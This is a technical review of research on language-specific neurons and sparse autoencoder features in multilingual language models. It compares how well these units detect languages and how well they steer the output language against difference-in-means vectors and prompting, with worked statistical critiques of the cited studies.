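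These numbers cover all active features, many of which represent the content of a sentence, so we can't tell from them whether a feature for Serbian stays active when the script changes. The three features that change could include one for Cyrillic and one for Latin letters, while a feature for Serbian could be among the 19 that stay. Or all the language-identity features could change and only the content features stay. Karne recorded only whether a feature was on, so a feature whose activation halved would still count as shared.

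A second part of the study followed individual features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Karne then used a language model to discard features whose labels described a script, particular tokens or a language. In layer 16, the remaining content features missed Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic about equally often, at 20.8% and 21.3%. In layer 53, the rates were 25.6% and 34.6%, so script also affects some content features, and more so late in the model. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because, when Karne checked 60 misses by hand, the concept named by the label was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. The miss rates also can't be generalized to the features most likely to represent language identity, because the selection removed them.

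*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), a smaller study, offers a better hint. It compared unrelated sentences in Gemma 3 models of five sizes. Two unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts had an average index of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences. The Serbian pairs shared neither script nor meaning, so some of the extra overlap could come from features for Serbian or for grammar. The gap was about 0.17 in the smallest model but 0.05 in the largest, and the study used only 30 sets of sentences.

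### Units selected for a language

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used LAPE to select language-associated neurons and SAE features in Llama and Gemma models, first on text in its normal script and then on the same text converted to Latin letters. The two selections overlapped less than they should have if the units represented a language regardless of script. Their Jaccard index was typically below 0.3 for both neurons and features. The units for converted text did not match the English ones either.

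Features depended on how text was written at least as much as neurons did, even though a feature may detect Hindi text more cleanly than a neuron does. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between neurons rose to about 0.3 in the middle layers, while the overlap between features stayed low throughout.

These results are compatible with Karne's, because most of the features active on a sentence can stay active when the script changes even if the few that LAPE selects for its language do not. The type of text may also matter. Karne objects that models rarely see languages such as Hindi in converted form, while Serbian speakers use both scripts. Verma and colleagues reply to a similar concern by showing that larger models can translate the converted text fairly well. But removing the accents and other marks from the converted text also changed most of the selected units, even though both versions used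 Latin letters. This suggests that many of the units respond to particular spellings or tokens more than to script. A more direct test would select features on Serbian Latin text and check whether they are active on the same text in Cyrillic.

Units that depend on script can still be important for controlling the output. Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of Hindi neurons in Llama 3.2 1B with averages from English text. When they did this to the neurons that LAPE selected only for the normal script, the model switched to fluent English. Doing the same to the neurons selected for both versions of Hindi changed perplexity by only 5%.

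A model needs cues other than script to separate languages that use the same alphabet, such as French and Spanish. Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence and selected the language-specific features and neurons again. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the selection stayed largely the same, with an overlap index often above 0.7. Several Latin-script languages kept fewer of their features, though not fewer of their neurons, which suggests that some of these features respond to short sequences of words. Arabic and Hebrew are easier cases because a single character usually identifies the script.

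## Removing one or two language features from Gemma

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Deng, Wan and colleagues looked for features specific to single languages in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Several of the languages share the Latin alphabet. They removed the top one or two features for a language and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in that language and in others. This tests whether the damage is limited to one language, which the Arabic and Hebrew examples could not show.

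### Scoring features by language

The texts came from Flores-200, a collection of English sentences with translations into 200 languages. Deng and colleagues used ten of them: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Arabic. Every language has the same sentences, so a difference in topic can't explain why a feature is active in only one language. They ran 100 sentences per language through each model and recorded the activations of SAE features in the residual stream. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope for Gemma and from a similar suite, Llama Scope, for Llama.

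They ranked the features by a monolinguality score. If μ_k is a feature's average activation over all tokens in language k, its score for language L is

ν_L = μ_L − (1/9) Σ_{k≠L} μ_k

Feature 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B had an average activation of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean, 1.98 on Thai, 0.52 on Vietnamese, 0.18 on Arabic and zero on the other four languages. The average over the nine languages other than Chinese is 9.86/9 ≈ 1.10, so the feature's Chinese score is 16.51 − 1.10 ≈ 15.4. Its activation on Japanese is still 28% of its activation on Chinese. Shared characters could explain that, but not the activation on Korean and Thai.

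For most languages the top feature scored far above the second, though for a few the second also scored high. Deng and colleagues conclude that one feature usually captures most of what is specific to a language. They left English out of the later tests because it is the main language of most models and therefore often behaves differently.

The score has two weaknesses. First, scores from different layers are not comparable, because they depend on the scale of the activations, which grows through the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the highest scores are below 10 in the first layer and several hundred in the last. Second, a feature shared by two languages can outrank a feature specific to one. A feature that averages 50 on both French and Spanish and zero elsewhere has a French score of 50 − 50/9 ≈ 44, which is higher than the score of a purely French feature that averages 40. LAPE ignores the strength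 of activations and would normally rank the purely French feature first.

### Nouns in the wrong language

A feature with a high Spanish score might respond only to common Spanish tokens. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each language, all ending in a noun, and then replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. For example, versions of one English sentence about a museum visit end in words such as "gallery", "galería" and "galerie". They measured each feature's activation on the noun, first on its own and then at the end of the sentence.

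Putting Spanish text before French and Korean nouns raised the Spanish feature's activation on those nouns, though not to its level on Spanish nouns. It also lowered the French feature's activation on French nouns and the Korean feature's activation on Korean nouns. Both effects were stronger in deeper layers, and stronger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The patterns were similar for other languages and in the other two models.

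The Spanish feature therefore doesn't only detect Spanish spellings, since a Korean noun contains none. Attention brings in information from earlier words, so the feature may represent the language of the passage, or the language the model expects next. The test can't distinguish between these, and five sentences per language is a small sample.

The result also makes "clean detection" harder to define. Bricken and colleagues checked their Arabic feature token by token. By that standard, a Spanish feature that is active on a Korean noun counts as an error, even if it correctly indicates that the sentence is in Spanish.

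### The damage from removing two features

To remove a language, the researchers projected the directions of its top two features out of the residual stream at each layer separately and measured the change in cross-entropy. In all three models, cross-entropy rose much more on text in that language than on text in other languages. Experiments with LangFIR, a later method for selecting language features, showed the same pattern.

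The increase in cross-entropy varied greatly between layers. Deng and colleagues plot the changes but do not list them in a table. In Gemma 2 2B, the scale of the plots runs to 8 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for removing French features and to 12 for Spanish and Thai features, which suggests increases of several nats in the worst layers. Increases that large would severely damage the model, since an increase of 5 nats multiplies perplexity by about 148. For comparison, a model guessing at random among Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a total cross-entropy of only about 12.5 nats.

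Removing the French features had almost no effect on Japanese in any layer. This is good evidence that the damage is narrow, because projection can change even tokens on which the features are inactive. However, cross-entropy on Spanish rose considerably in some layers.

### Synergy and a shared feature

Deng and colleagues also removed the two French features one at a time. In some layers, removing both at once raised cross-entropy on French by much more than the sum of the two separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect roughly equaled the sum. They call the French result synergy and conclude that features for the same language work together.

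Cross-entropy can produce this pattern even when two features contribute independently. Suppose the model is choosing between the correct French token and an English one, and the French token's logit is higher by m. The cross-entropy is then ln(1 + e^−m). Each French feature contributes 4 to m, and everything else contributes −2.

| Features removed | m | Cross-entropy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
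| None | 6 | 0.002 | – |
| One | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Both | −2 | 2.127 | 2.12 |

Removing both French features does over eight times as much damage as removing each one separately and adding the effects, even though the features themselves add linearly. The model still prefers French while one of them remains. For small changes in m the curve is nearly straight, which could explain why the effects on Spanish and Japanese were additive. The synergy may therefore mean only that each feature is a backup for the other. Even so, removing a single feature can badly understate how much French information a dictionary contains.

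The damage to Spanish has a simpler explanation. In six of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers (7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15), the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, so removing the French features also removed a leading Spanish one. The same feature can have a high monolinguality score for two languages, as the example of the shared feature showed. A stricter selection rule might have spared Spanish, but it might also have removed less French.

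French and Spanish therefore still overlap in features, as Tang and colleagues found they do in neurons, and a label such as "French feature" can obscure this overlap.

### Using features to gate a steering vector

Language features can also control when another intervention is applied. The usual steering vector for switching from French to Japanese is the average activation on Japanese text minus the average on French text:

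v = mean(x | Japanese) − mean(x | French)

Researchers call this a difference in means, or DiffMean. Adding v to every token also disturbs text that isn't French, and adding it at several layers can push activations far from their normal range. Deng and colleagues therefore added v only on tokens where the top two French features were active:

x′ = x + v if the French features are active, and x′ = x otherwise

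The researchers tested this on two tasks. In the first, the model had to name the language of a text, and they tried to make it name a different one. As they increased the number of steered layers from one to three, the gated method worked better and the ordinary one worse. The gated method also caused less damage to other languages. In most cases, it caused less damage when steering three layers than the ordinary method did when steering one.

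In the second task, the model had to continue a text in a different language. The success rate is the language accuracy of the continuations. The table shows averages over nine languages, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Success, ungated, one layer | Success, gated, three layers | Cross-entropy on other languages, ungated | Cross-entropy on other languages, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
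| Gemma 2 2B | 88.9% | 88.5% | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.0% | 88.1% | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 89.7% | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The gated method had a higher success rate in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and language, and lower cross-entropy on other languages in 25. One large exception was Chinese in Gemma 2 2B, where gating lowered the success rate from 84.7% to 71.9%.

The clearest benefit is the smaller side effect, which follows almost directly from the design. If the French features are inactive on Korean text, the method doesn't affect Korean text. The success rates don't isolate the effect of gating, because the gated method steers at three layers and the ungated method at one. They also measure only the language of the continuation, not whether it makes sense.

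This method uses the features to determine when to steer and v to set the direction. The experiment is therefore evidence that features are useful detectors, but it does not show that adding a feature gives stronger control than adding a difference in means. A group of neurons or an ordinary language classifier might have worked equally well as the gate.

### No comparison with neurons

Deng and colleagues did not compare features with neurons in any of these experiments. They argue that superposition makes neurons unreliable and cite earlier work that found features more interpretable, but the only alternative they tested was the ungated steering vector. Their study therefore cannot show that features detect languages more cleanly than neurons do, or that removing features causes less damage elsewhere than removing neurons.

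Removing one or two directions from Gemma can be enough to severely damage the model's ability in a language. Tang and colleagues switched off far more units, thousands of neurons, but the numbers are not comparable because one direction in the residual stream can combine the outputs of many neurons. A fair comparison would have to match the damage to French and also choose the neurons and features by the same rule, since the monolinguality score and LAPE rank different units highly.

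### Writing French and understanding it

Deng and colleagues describe the damage as a loss of capabilities in one language. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026), a workshop study of Gemma 3, challenges that description. It tested whether the model could still produce, comprehend and translate a language after a feature specific to that language was suppressed. Removing a single French feature suppressed the model's French output but left intact its comprehension of French and its performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The study concludes that such interventions change what the model tends to write without changing its knowledge.

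This is compatible with the large increases in cross-entropy. Suppose that removing a French feature makes the model put 95% of its probability on English words and divide the other 5% among French words in the same proportions as before. Every French word has one-twentieth of its former probability, so cross-entropy on French text rises by ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats. But the relative probabilities of the French words are unchanged, and the model may understand the text as well as before.

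Cross-entropy cannot show whether a model has lost its knowledge of French or only its tendency to write French. Testing comprehension requires a task that the model can complete without writing French, such as translating a French passage into English. The layer also matters, because if earlier layers have already extracted the meaning of a French sentence, removing a French feature from a later layer may affect only the choice of output language.

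Neuron experiments show signs of the same split between producing a language and understanding it. In Mondal and colleagues' tests, zeroing Vietnamese neurons barely affected the labels Llama chose in a natural language inference task, while zeroing Hindi or Chinese neurons did much more harm to its written answers to questions. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a feature that stops French output while sparing comprehension is not necessarily more precise than a group of neurons, which might do the same on the same tests.

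"Intact" could still include small losses, and one French feature may not be typical. The result still matters for claims about removal, because suppressing output is enough to stop a model from replying in French but may only hide its knowledge of the language.

### Reducing unwanted language switching

Stopping unwanted output is useful in itself because multilingual models sometimes insert words from a language the user did not ask for. Researchers at Alibaba call this unexpected code-switching and have used language features to study and reduce it. The Qwen Team (2026) released SAEs for seven Qwen models in *Qwen-Scope*. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features active on the response, found one for Chinese near the top and suppressed it, after which the model answered entirely in English.

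*SASFT* (Deng, Wan et al., 2025) studied the problem more systematically in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using responses that unexpectedly switched to Chinese. The Chinese feature's pre-activation, which is its value before the nonlinearity sets negative numbers to zero, rose on average over the tokens leading up to the switch. Subtracting the feature's direction at the last token before the switch made the model switch less often, and larger subtractions had larger effects. Subtracting an English feature made little difference.

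This suggests that the Chinese feature helps to cause the switch. The intervention is not a practical solution, because the researchers already knew where each switch would occur. They also had to subtract a large amount, which they attribute to Chinese features in earlier layers that the intervention left untouched. Unlike projection, the intervention subtracted a fixed multiple of the direction regardless of how much was present, so a large multiple could push the activation well below its normal value.

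Their solution, SASFT, trains the model to keep these features down by itself. It adds a second term to the usual loss for fine-tuning:

L = L_cross-entropy + λ · average of Σ_s ReLU(f_s(x) − α_j)

The sum runs over the features of the unwanted language, f_s(x) is a feature's pre-activation, and α_j is its average on text in language j. For example, when the model is trained to avoid switching to Chinese, the term penalises a Chinese feature that rises above its average on Thai text. The term does not apply to Chinese text, so the model can still write Chinese when it should.

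The table gives the percentage of responses containing any of the unwanted language after ordinary fine-tuning and after SASFT, using the larger of two training sets.

| Model | Chinese | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.22 | 3.45 → 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 → 0.41 | 0.12 → 0.01 | 0.81 → 0.13 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.81 → 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.36 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 → 0.66 | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.43 → 0.07 |

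The rate of language switching fell in every case, usually by more than half, but most of the starting rates were below 1%. Chinese was the hardest to suppress in the larger Qwen model, where the rate fell by only 31%. The researchers identified switches by script, so these results do not show whether the method would stop a model from mixing languages that share a script, such as French and Spanish.

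Some of the benefit does not depend on features. A simpler method, which penalises the probability of tokens from the unwanted language during training, reduced the rate of Chinese in Qwen3 8B from 0.96% to 0.70%, almost as far as SASFT did. The gap was wider in other cases, such as Gemma 2 9B, where the token penalty raised the rate from 0.78% to 0.96% while SASFT lowered it to 0.41%.

The model's scores on tests of general ability are mixed, although *Qwen-Scope* describes these abilities as maintained or slightly improved. When Qwen3 8B was trained on the smaller training set to avoid Chinese, SASFT scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on a coding test, but 2.1 points lower on MMLU and 2.9 lower on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. The baselines again did not include a neuron-based method, so it is unknown whether penalizing Chinese neurons would have worked as well.

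## Switching the output language with one feature or many neurons

Removing a language feature can stop a model from writing in that language. Adding one tests the separate claim that features give stronger control over the output. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the output language of Gemma 2 by adding a single feature at a single layer. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to three models and compared it with Kojima's neuron method and with naming the language in the prompt.

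### Single features in Gemma 2

Chou and colleagues selected features by comparing English with one other language at a time. They ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through Gemma 2 2B and 9B, encoded the residual stream at every layer with Gemma Scope SAEs, and computed for each feature j

Δ_j = mean(z_j | target language) − mean(z_j | English)

They kept the three features with the largest differences at each layer. Computing the score from only the last token of each sentence worked better than averaging over all tokens. One possible reason is that most sentences end in a full stop, which looks the same in English, French and Spanish. A feature that distinguishes these languages there can't be detecting the spelling of the current token.

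To steer the model, they raised the feature's activation by Δ_j, the usual difference between the two languages, which adds Δ_j d_j to the residual stream. Andrylie and colleagues instead used a multiple of the feature's maximum activation. The steered model then continued 500 unfinished English sentences, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because", for up to 50 tokens. The table shows the best feature for each language in Gemma 2 9B. Similarity is a measure of meaning, explained below.

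| Target language | Language accuracy, feature | Language accuracy, prompt | Similarity, feature | Similarity, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.509 | 0.277 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.458 | 0.595 |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.395 | 0.477 |

The prompting results come from a different model, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The prompt was "Please generate in" and the name of the language, followed by the unfinished English sentence. This request is ambiguous because the natural way to finish an English sentence is in English. The accuracy figures are good evidence that one feature can switch the output language, but weak evidence that steering works better than prompting.

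Features in early layers had almost no effect. For Spanish and French, the best results came from layers 29 to 36 of 42. Chou and colleagues also looked for the source of these features by measuring how closely each attention head's output aligned with a feature's direction. In layer 29, head 12 contributed far more than any other head to the feature for each of the four languages, but only when the text was in that language. Head 1 played a similar role in layer 23. In layers 30 to 33, most of the signal came from layer 29. The researchers did not switch the heads off, so it is unknown whether steering or normal writing in these languages depends on them.

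### Whether the meaning survives

Chou and colleagues used LaBSE to check whether steering preserved meaning. LaBSE is a model that converts sentences into vectors so that translations end up close together. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the English prompt and the steered output, and scored outputs in the wrong language as zero. For comparison, pairs of unsteered English continuations of the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.456. The steered scores are close to this, and they conclude that steering can preserve meaning.

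The reference point measures the similarity between two continuations, while the steered scores measure the similarity between a continuation and its prompt, so the two are not quite comparable. The scores also mix language choice with meaning, because outputs in the wrong language count as zero. Dividing each score by the language accuracy gives the average similarity among outputs in the right language, which is 0.46 to 0.52 for steering and 0.74 to 0.78 for prompting. When the prompted model wrote in the right language, its text therefore stayed much closer to the prompt. Some of that difference may come from instruction tuning, or from outputs that mostly translate the prompt instead of continuing it.

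Many of the published samples are fluent and on topic, but some are not. One Chinese continuation of "Replication in experiments ensures" turns into a multiple-choice exam with a question about wind farm equipment. A Japanese continuation of a sentence about inflation explains how to use the Japanese word for "influence". Another Japanese sample attaches Japanese particles to the English words "It" and "They". A classifier could label all three as being in the target language.

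### Features and neurons on the same task

Zwirner and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. They scored each feature on 1,000 parallel sentences in these languages and English. Their score is almost the same as Deng and colleagues' monolinguality score, but it uses the feature's median activation in each sentence instead of the mean. Since SAE activations are never negative, a feature must be active on about half of a sentence's tokens to have a median above zero. The median therefore favours features that stay active throughout a passage over features for particular words.

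They kept the top three features per layer and added one at a time to the residual stream, using the feature's score as the strength. For the neuron method, they followed Kojima and colleagues, who set 2,000 neurons to their median values on target-language text.

The main test was Kojima's translation task, in which the prompt does not name the target language, so only the intervention indicates it. In the prompting condition, the prompt names the language and there is no intervention. There were 100 outputs for each model and language. The table shows averages over the five languages, calculated from the published results.

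| Model | Accuracy, neurons | Accuracy, one feature | Accuracy, prompting | BLEU, neurons | BLEU, one feature | BLEU, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 96% | 98% | 0.9 | 9.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% | 91% | 97% | 5.4 | 11.7 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 91% | 95% | 11.2 | 14.8 | 30.7 |
| All | 25% | 93% | 97% | 5.9 | 11.8 | 32.1 |

The single feature beat the neurons on both measures in all 15 combinations. The neurons were also much less consistent. In Llama, they produced German 80% of the time but Chinese only 1% of the time. The lowest accuracy for a feature was 74%, also for Chinese in Llama.

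Prompting was slightly better than the feature in language accuracy and much better in BLEU. Prompting reached 97% accuracy in Gemma 2 9B, but averaged 59% in Chou and colleagues' test of the instruction-tuned version. How well prompting works evidently depends a great deal on the task and the wording.

Zwirner and colleagues also steered the models with only the start-of-text marker as a prompt. The best features reached language accuracies of up to 88%, and later layers again worked best. They did not run the neuron method in this setting.

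### Control without precision

A feature that brings language accuracy to 93% but BLEU to only 12 controls the output language, but imprecisely. A precise intervention would change the language without affecting the rest of the task, so its BLEU score would be close to that of prompting.

Zwirner and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to extra text that the model writes after the translation. Their samples usually begin with a recognisable translation. After a Spanish one, the model repeated "2.2.2.2" until it reached the length limit, and after a German one, it invented another English sentence to translate. They calculated BLEU on the first 128 tokens, so this extra text lowered the scores.

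Extra text can lower BLEU substantially because it reduces the share of the output that matches the reference. Suppose a 40-token translation would score 38 by itself. If the model adds 88 unrelated tokens, the output becomes about three times as long with the same number of matches, so the matching share falls to about 30% of its former value. BLEU then falls to between 11 and 12, close to the average for features. If most steered outputs continued past the translation and most prompted outputs did not, this could explain nearly all of the gap.

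It is also unclear whether steering causes the extra text. These models are not instruction-tuned, and such models often continue a pattern by adding another example. Kojima and colleagues dealt with this by scoring only the first line of each output. Zwirner and colleagues do not mention doing so, and the extra text starts on a new line in all five samples they print. Scoring only the first line would show how good the translations are.

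The samples produced with the feature are probably somewhat worse than the prompted ones. The German sample begins "Auf Montag" instead of "Am Montag" and keeps English word order. The Chinese sample leaves out the verb in a sentence about a plane crash. In both, the feature seems to have changed the words to the target language without fully changing the grammar, though five samples are too few to measure this.

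The BLEU scores also cast doubt on whether features produce better translations than neurons when both get the language right. For French in Llama, the neurons had an accuracy of 58% and a BLEU score of 18.0, while the feature had 99% and 22.6. If only French outputs contributed to BLEU, the score per successful output would be about 31 for the neurons and 23 for the feature. This calculation is rough because BLEU is not an average over sentences, outputs in the wrong language can still match names and numbers, and the neurons may have succeeded on easier sentences. But it suggests that the feature's advantage is mostly that it switches the language more often.

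Zwirner and colleagues repeated the translation test at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the default steering strength. Halving the strength sharply reduced accuracy and BLEU. Raising it by half increased accuracy substantially and BLEU slightly, but did not close the gap with prompting. The method therefore tolerates some variation in strength, although they expect that much larger values would eventually damage the text, as fixing too many neurons did in Kojima's experiments.

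### Answering questions in another language

On a second task, steering controlled the output language better than prompting. Zwirner and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B an English passage and an English question from MLQA, a multilingual question-answering dataset, and tried to make it answer in German, Spanish or Chinese. They used 100 questions per language, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was correct.

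| Target language | Method | Answers in target language | Correct and in target language | Correct among answers in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Feature | 38% | 27% | 71% |
| German | Prompt | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| German | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Feature | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish | Prompt | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Feature | 82% | 46% | 58% |
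| Chinese | Prompt | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

The paper defines the fourth column as the share of all answers that were correct, but its numbers almost exactly match the product of the other two columns, so a correct answer in English apparently counted as wrong. Most of the improvement in that column therefore comes from language choice. The last column is a better measure of answer quality, and it shows no clear difference between the methods. Some of its percentages are based on very few answers. For example, the 65% for prompting in Chinese is 13 correct answers out of 20.

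Prompting was again not a strong baseline. The instruction was a note in brackets after the word "Answer", following a long English passage, and the model had no instruction tuning. Zwirner and colleagues suggest that prompting failed because the task was too hard for a model of this size. A clearer prompt or an instruction-tuned model might have done much better. Still, *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026), which kept tuning and test data separate, also found that prompting did better on translation and steering did better on question answering.

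Combining the feature with the prompt worked best in every language, most strikingly in German. There, each alone succeeded in just over a third of cases. If they worked independently, at least one would succeed about 60% of the time, but together they reached 84%. Zwirner and colleagues suggest that steering strengthens the model's response to the prompt.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt and the feature both raise the logit of German words, but neither raises it enough alone. The researchers did not report a baseline, but suppose the model would answer in German 5% of the time with no prompt or steering. In log-odds, the prompt raises this from −2.94 to −0.58, and the feature raises it to −0.49. Adding both increases to −2.94 gives 1.88, or 87%, which is close to the observed result. The two effects could therefore be additive, without the feature or the prompt changing how the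 other works.

The combined method still did not control when the model stopped writing. *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models*, a companion paper by Zwirner, Hu and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed, includes sample outputs in which the model answers the question and then writes another one. In the Chinese sample, the new question comes with an instruction not to use Chinese.

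### Why the comparison with neurons is not settled

The gap between 25% and 93% is large, but the feature method was the best of many candidates, while the neuron method had a single setting. Zwirner and colleagues had three candidate features per layer for each language, which makes 78 in Gemma 2 2B, 96 in Llama and 126 in Gemma 2 9B. They reported the feature with the highest sum of language accuracy and BLEU, apparently selecting it on the same outputs that they used for the final scores.

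The best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is. If a feature's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on 100 outputs has a standard error of 3 points, and the best of 20 such features would score about 96% on average by chance. This effect could explain small differences between features and prompting, but it is far too small to explain a gap of 68 points. The search itself is a more important advantage, because it let the researchers find a good layer and a good feature for each language. A fair test would give both methods the same number of attempts on one set of sentences and then compare the winners on another.

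The selection rule may also have lowered the feature's BLEU score. Accuracy varies much more than BLEU, so it largely determines the sum. A feature with 100% accuracy and a BLEU score of 10 would rank above one with 85% accuracy and a BLEU score of 20, even though the second might be more useful for translation.

Kojima and colleagues developed the neuron settings on older models. On the same kind of translation task, their method averaged 67% accuracy and a BLEU score of 15.5 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 45% and 11.2 in Zwirner and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1. This suggests that 2,000 neurons may not be right for every model, though it does not show that the later test was wrong, because the models and scoring rules differ. Neuron methods have also improved. Gurgurov and colleagues had more success in Llama 3.1 when they added to the activations of target-language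 neurons than when they replaced them, and Zwirner and colleagues did not test this version.

Kojima's method overwrites neurons in many layers, whereas feature steering adds one vector to the residual stream at one layer and leaves the existing activation in place. Feature steering may have worked better because the feature isolates the language better, or because adding a vector to the residual stream in a late layer works better than overwriting neurons. Separating these explanations would require adding a vector at the same layer that points toward the target language but does not come from an SAE. Neither Chou and colleagues nor Zwirner and colleagues did this.

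## Features and neurons against a plain difference in means

Steering with a feature means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. Researchers can take this vector from an SAE or compute one by subtracting a model's average activation on one language from its average on another. Deng and colleagues used this difference in means in their gated method. It is a natural baseline for both features and neurons because it requires no dictionary and no selection of units.

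### A direction made from two averages

To steer from English toward French, researchers average the model's activations over all the tokens of a French corpus and subtract the same average for an English corpus. They usually scale the difference, v, to length 1 and add α times the result to the residual stream at one layer.

Suppose each activation is the sum of a part for content, a part for language and a part for everything else. If the two corpora cover the same content, the content parts have the same average, so subtracting one corpus's mean activation from the other's cancels them. The language part is present throughout each corpus, so it remains in the difference, v. Translations of the same sentences nearly match in content. With ordinary web text, v also includes average differences in topic, style and layout.

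A difference in means works even if the language signal is not sparse. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates. If French text shifted each of them by only 0.1 standard deviations, and they otherwise varied independently, no single coordinate would be enough to identify French. Along the combined direction, however, the shift would be 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4 standard deviations. The difference in means, v, captures the whole shift, however many coordinates it is spread across, but it does not show which of its parts matter.

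### CLaS-Bench

In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) compared the difference in means with neurons, SAE directions and prompting in 32 languages. They machine-translated 70 open-ended English questions into the other languages and had native speakers correct the translations. For each target language, the model receives all 70 questions in all 32 languages, or 2,240 prompts, and each method has to make it answer in the target language.

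The benchmark has two measures. Language forcing, F, is the language accuracy of the answers. Relevance, R, comes from a judge model, Qwen3 8B, which rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for content and coherence while ignoring its language. The researchers rescale the average rating to run from 0 to 1. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the two:

S = 2FR / (F + R)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a method can't score well by producing nonsense in the right language. But it combines averages, not scores for individual answers. If half the answers were nonsense in the right language and the other half were good answers in the wrong language, F, R and S would all be 0.5, even though no answer was both good and in the right language.

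For the neuron method, the researchers selected neurons with LAPE, activated those of the target language and set those of other languages to zero. For prompting, they added an instruction such as "Respond in German", written in English or in the target language. They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Llama, forcing | Llama, relevance | Llama, score | Aya, forcing | Aya, relevance | Aya, score |
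|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 92.1 | 83.1 |
| Neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| Prompt in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 94.7 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| Prompt in target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 88.9 |
| SAE difference in means | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | – | – | – |

Neurons did much better than SAE directions in Llama, scoring higher in all 32 languages. The difference in means did slightly better than neurons, scoring higher in 23 languages and lower in eight. The comparison does not include an SAE for Aya because nobody had published one.

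The difference in means beat all other methods only in the Llama averages, although the paper's abstract describes it as consistently better. In Aya, prompting was clearly best and the neurons were a point ahead of the difference in means. The two sets of averages are also not quite comparable, because the Llama averages combine average forcing with average relevance, while the Aya ones average the scores of individual languages. Averaging the individual language scores for Llama too gives about 82 for the difference in means, 78 for neurons, 64 for the English prompt and 38 for the SAE, which leaves the order unchanged.

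Prompting failed in Llama mainly because the model tended to answer in the language of the question. When told to respond in English, it did so only 3.7% of the time, and nearly all of those questions were probably already in English. The difference in means produced English 96.3% of the time. But prompting did better for languages with little training data, scoring 80 for Georgian, 69 for Maltese and 84 for Swahili, compared with 33, 16 and 50 for the difference in means. Averaging a model's activations may work poorly for a language that the model barely represents.

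Intervening on neurons also worked poorly for such languages. In Aya, it produced Swahili 99.5% of the time, but the relevance of those answers was only 14%. Kojima and colleagues found the same weakness when they forced German, with the model writing in the right language but not doing the task.

### Good detectors that steer badly

*CLaS-Bench* also tested two directions designed to tell languages apart. One was the weight vector of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward, yet steering with their weight vectors produced the target language only 34% of the time in Llama. The other direction came from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses

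w = Σ⁻¹(μ_target − μ_others)

where the μ terms are average activations and Σ describes how activations vary within a language. LDA produced the target language only 14% of the time.

*CLaS-Bench* suggests that these methods overfit their training data. The formula offers another possible explanation. Suppose the average French and English activations differ by 3 along one axis, where tokens of the same language have a variance of 9, and by 0.3 along another, where the variance is 0.01. LDA gives the axes weights of 3/9 ≈ 0.33 and 0.3/0.01 = 30, so w points almost entirely along the second axis. That axis distinguishes the languages better, because they are three standard deviations apart on it instead of one. But the difference between them on that axis is only a tenth as large as on the first, so pushing an English activation along it does little to make it resemble a French one.

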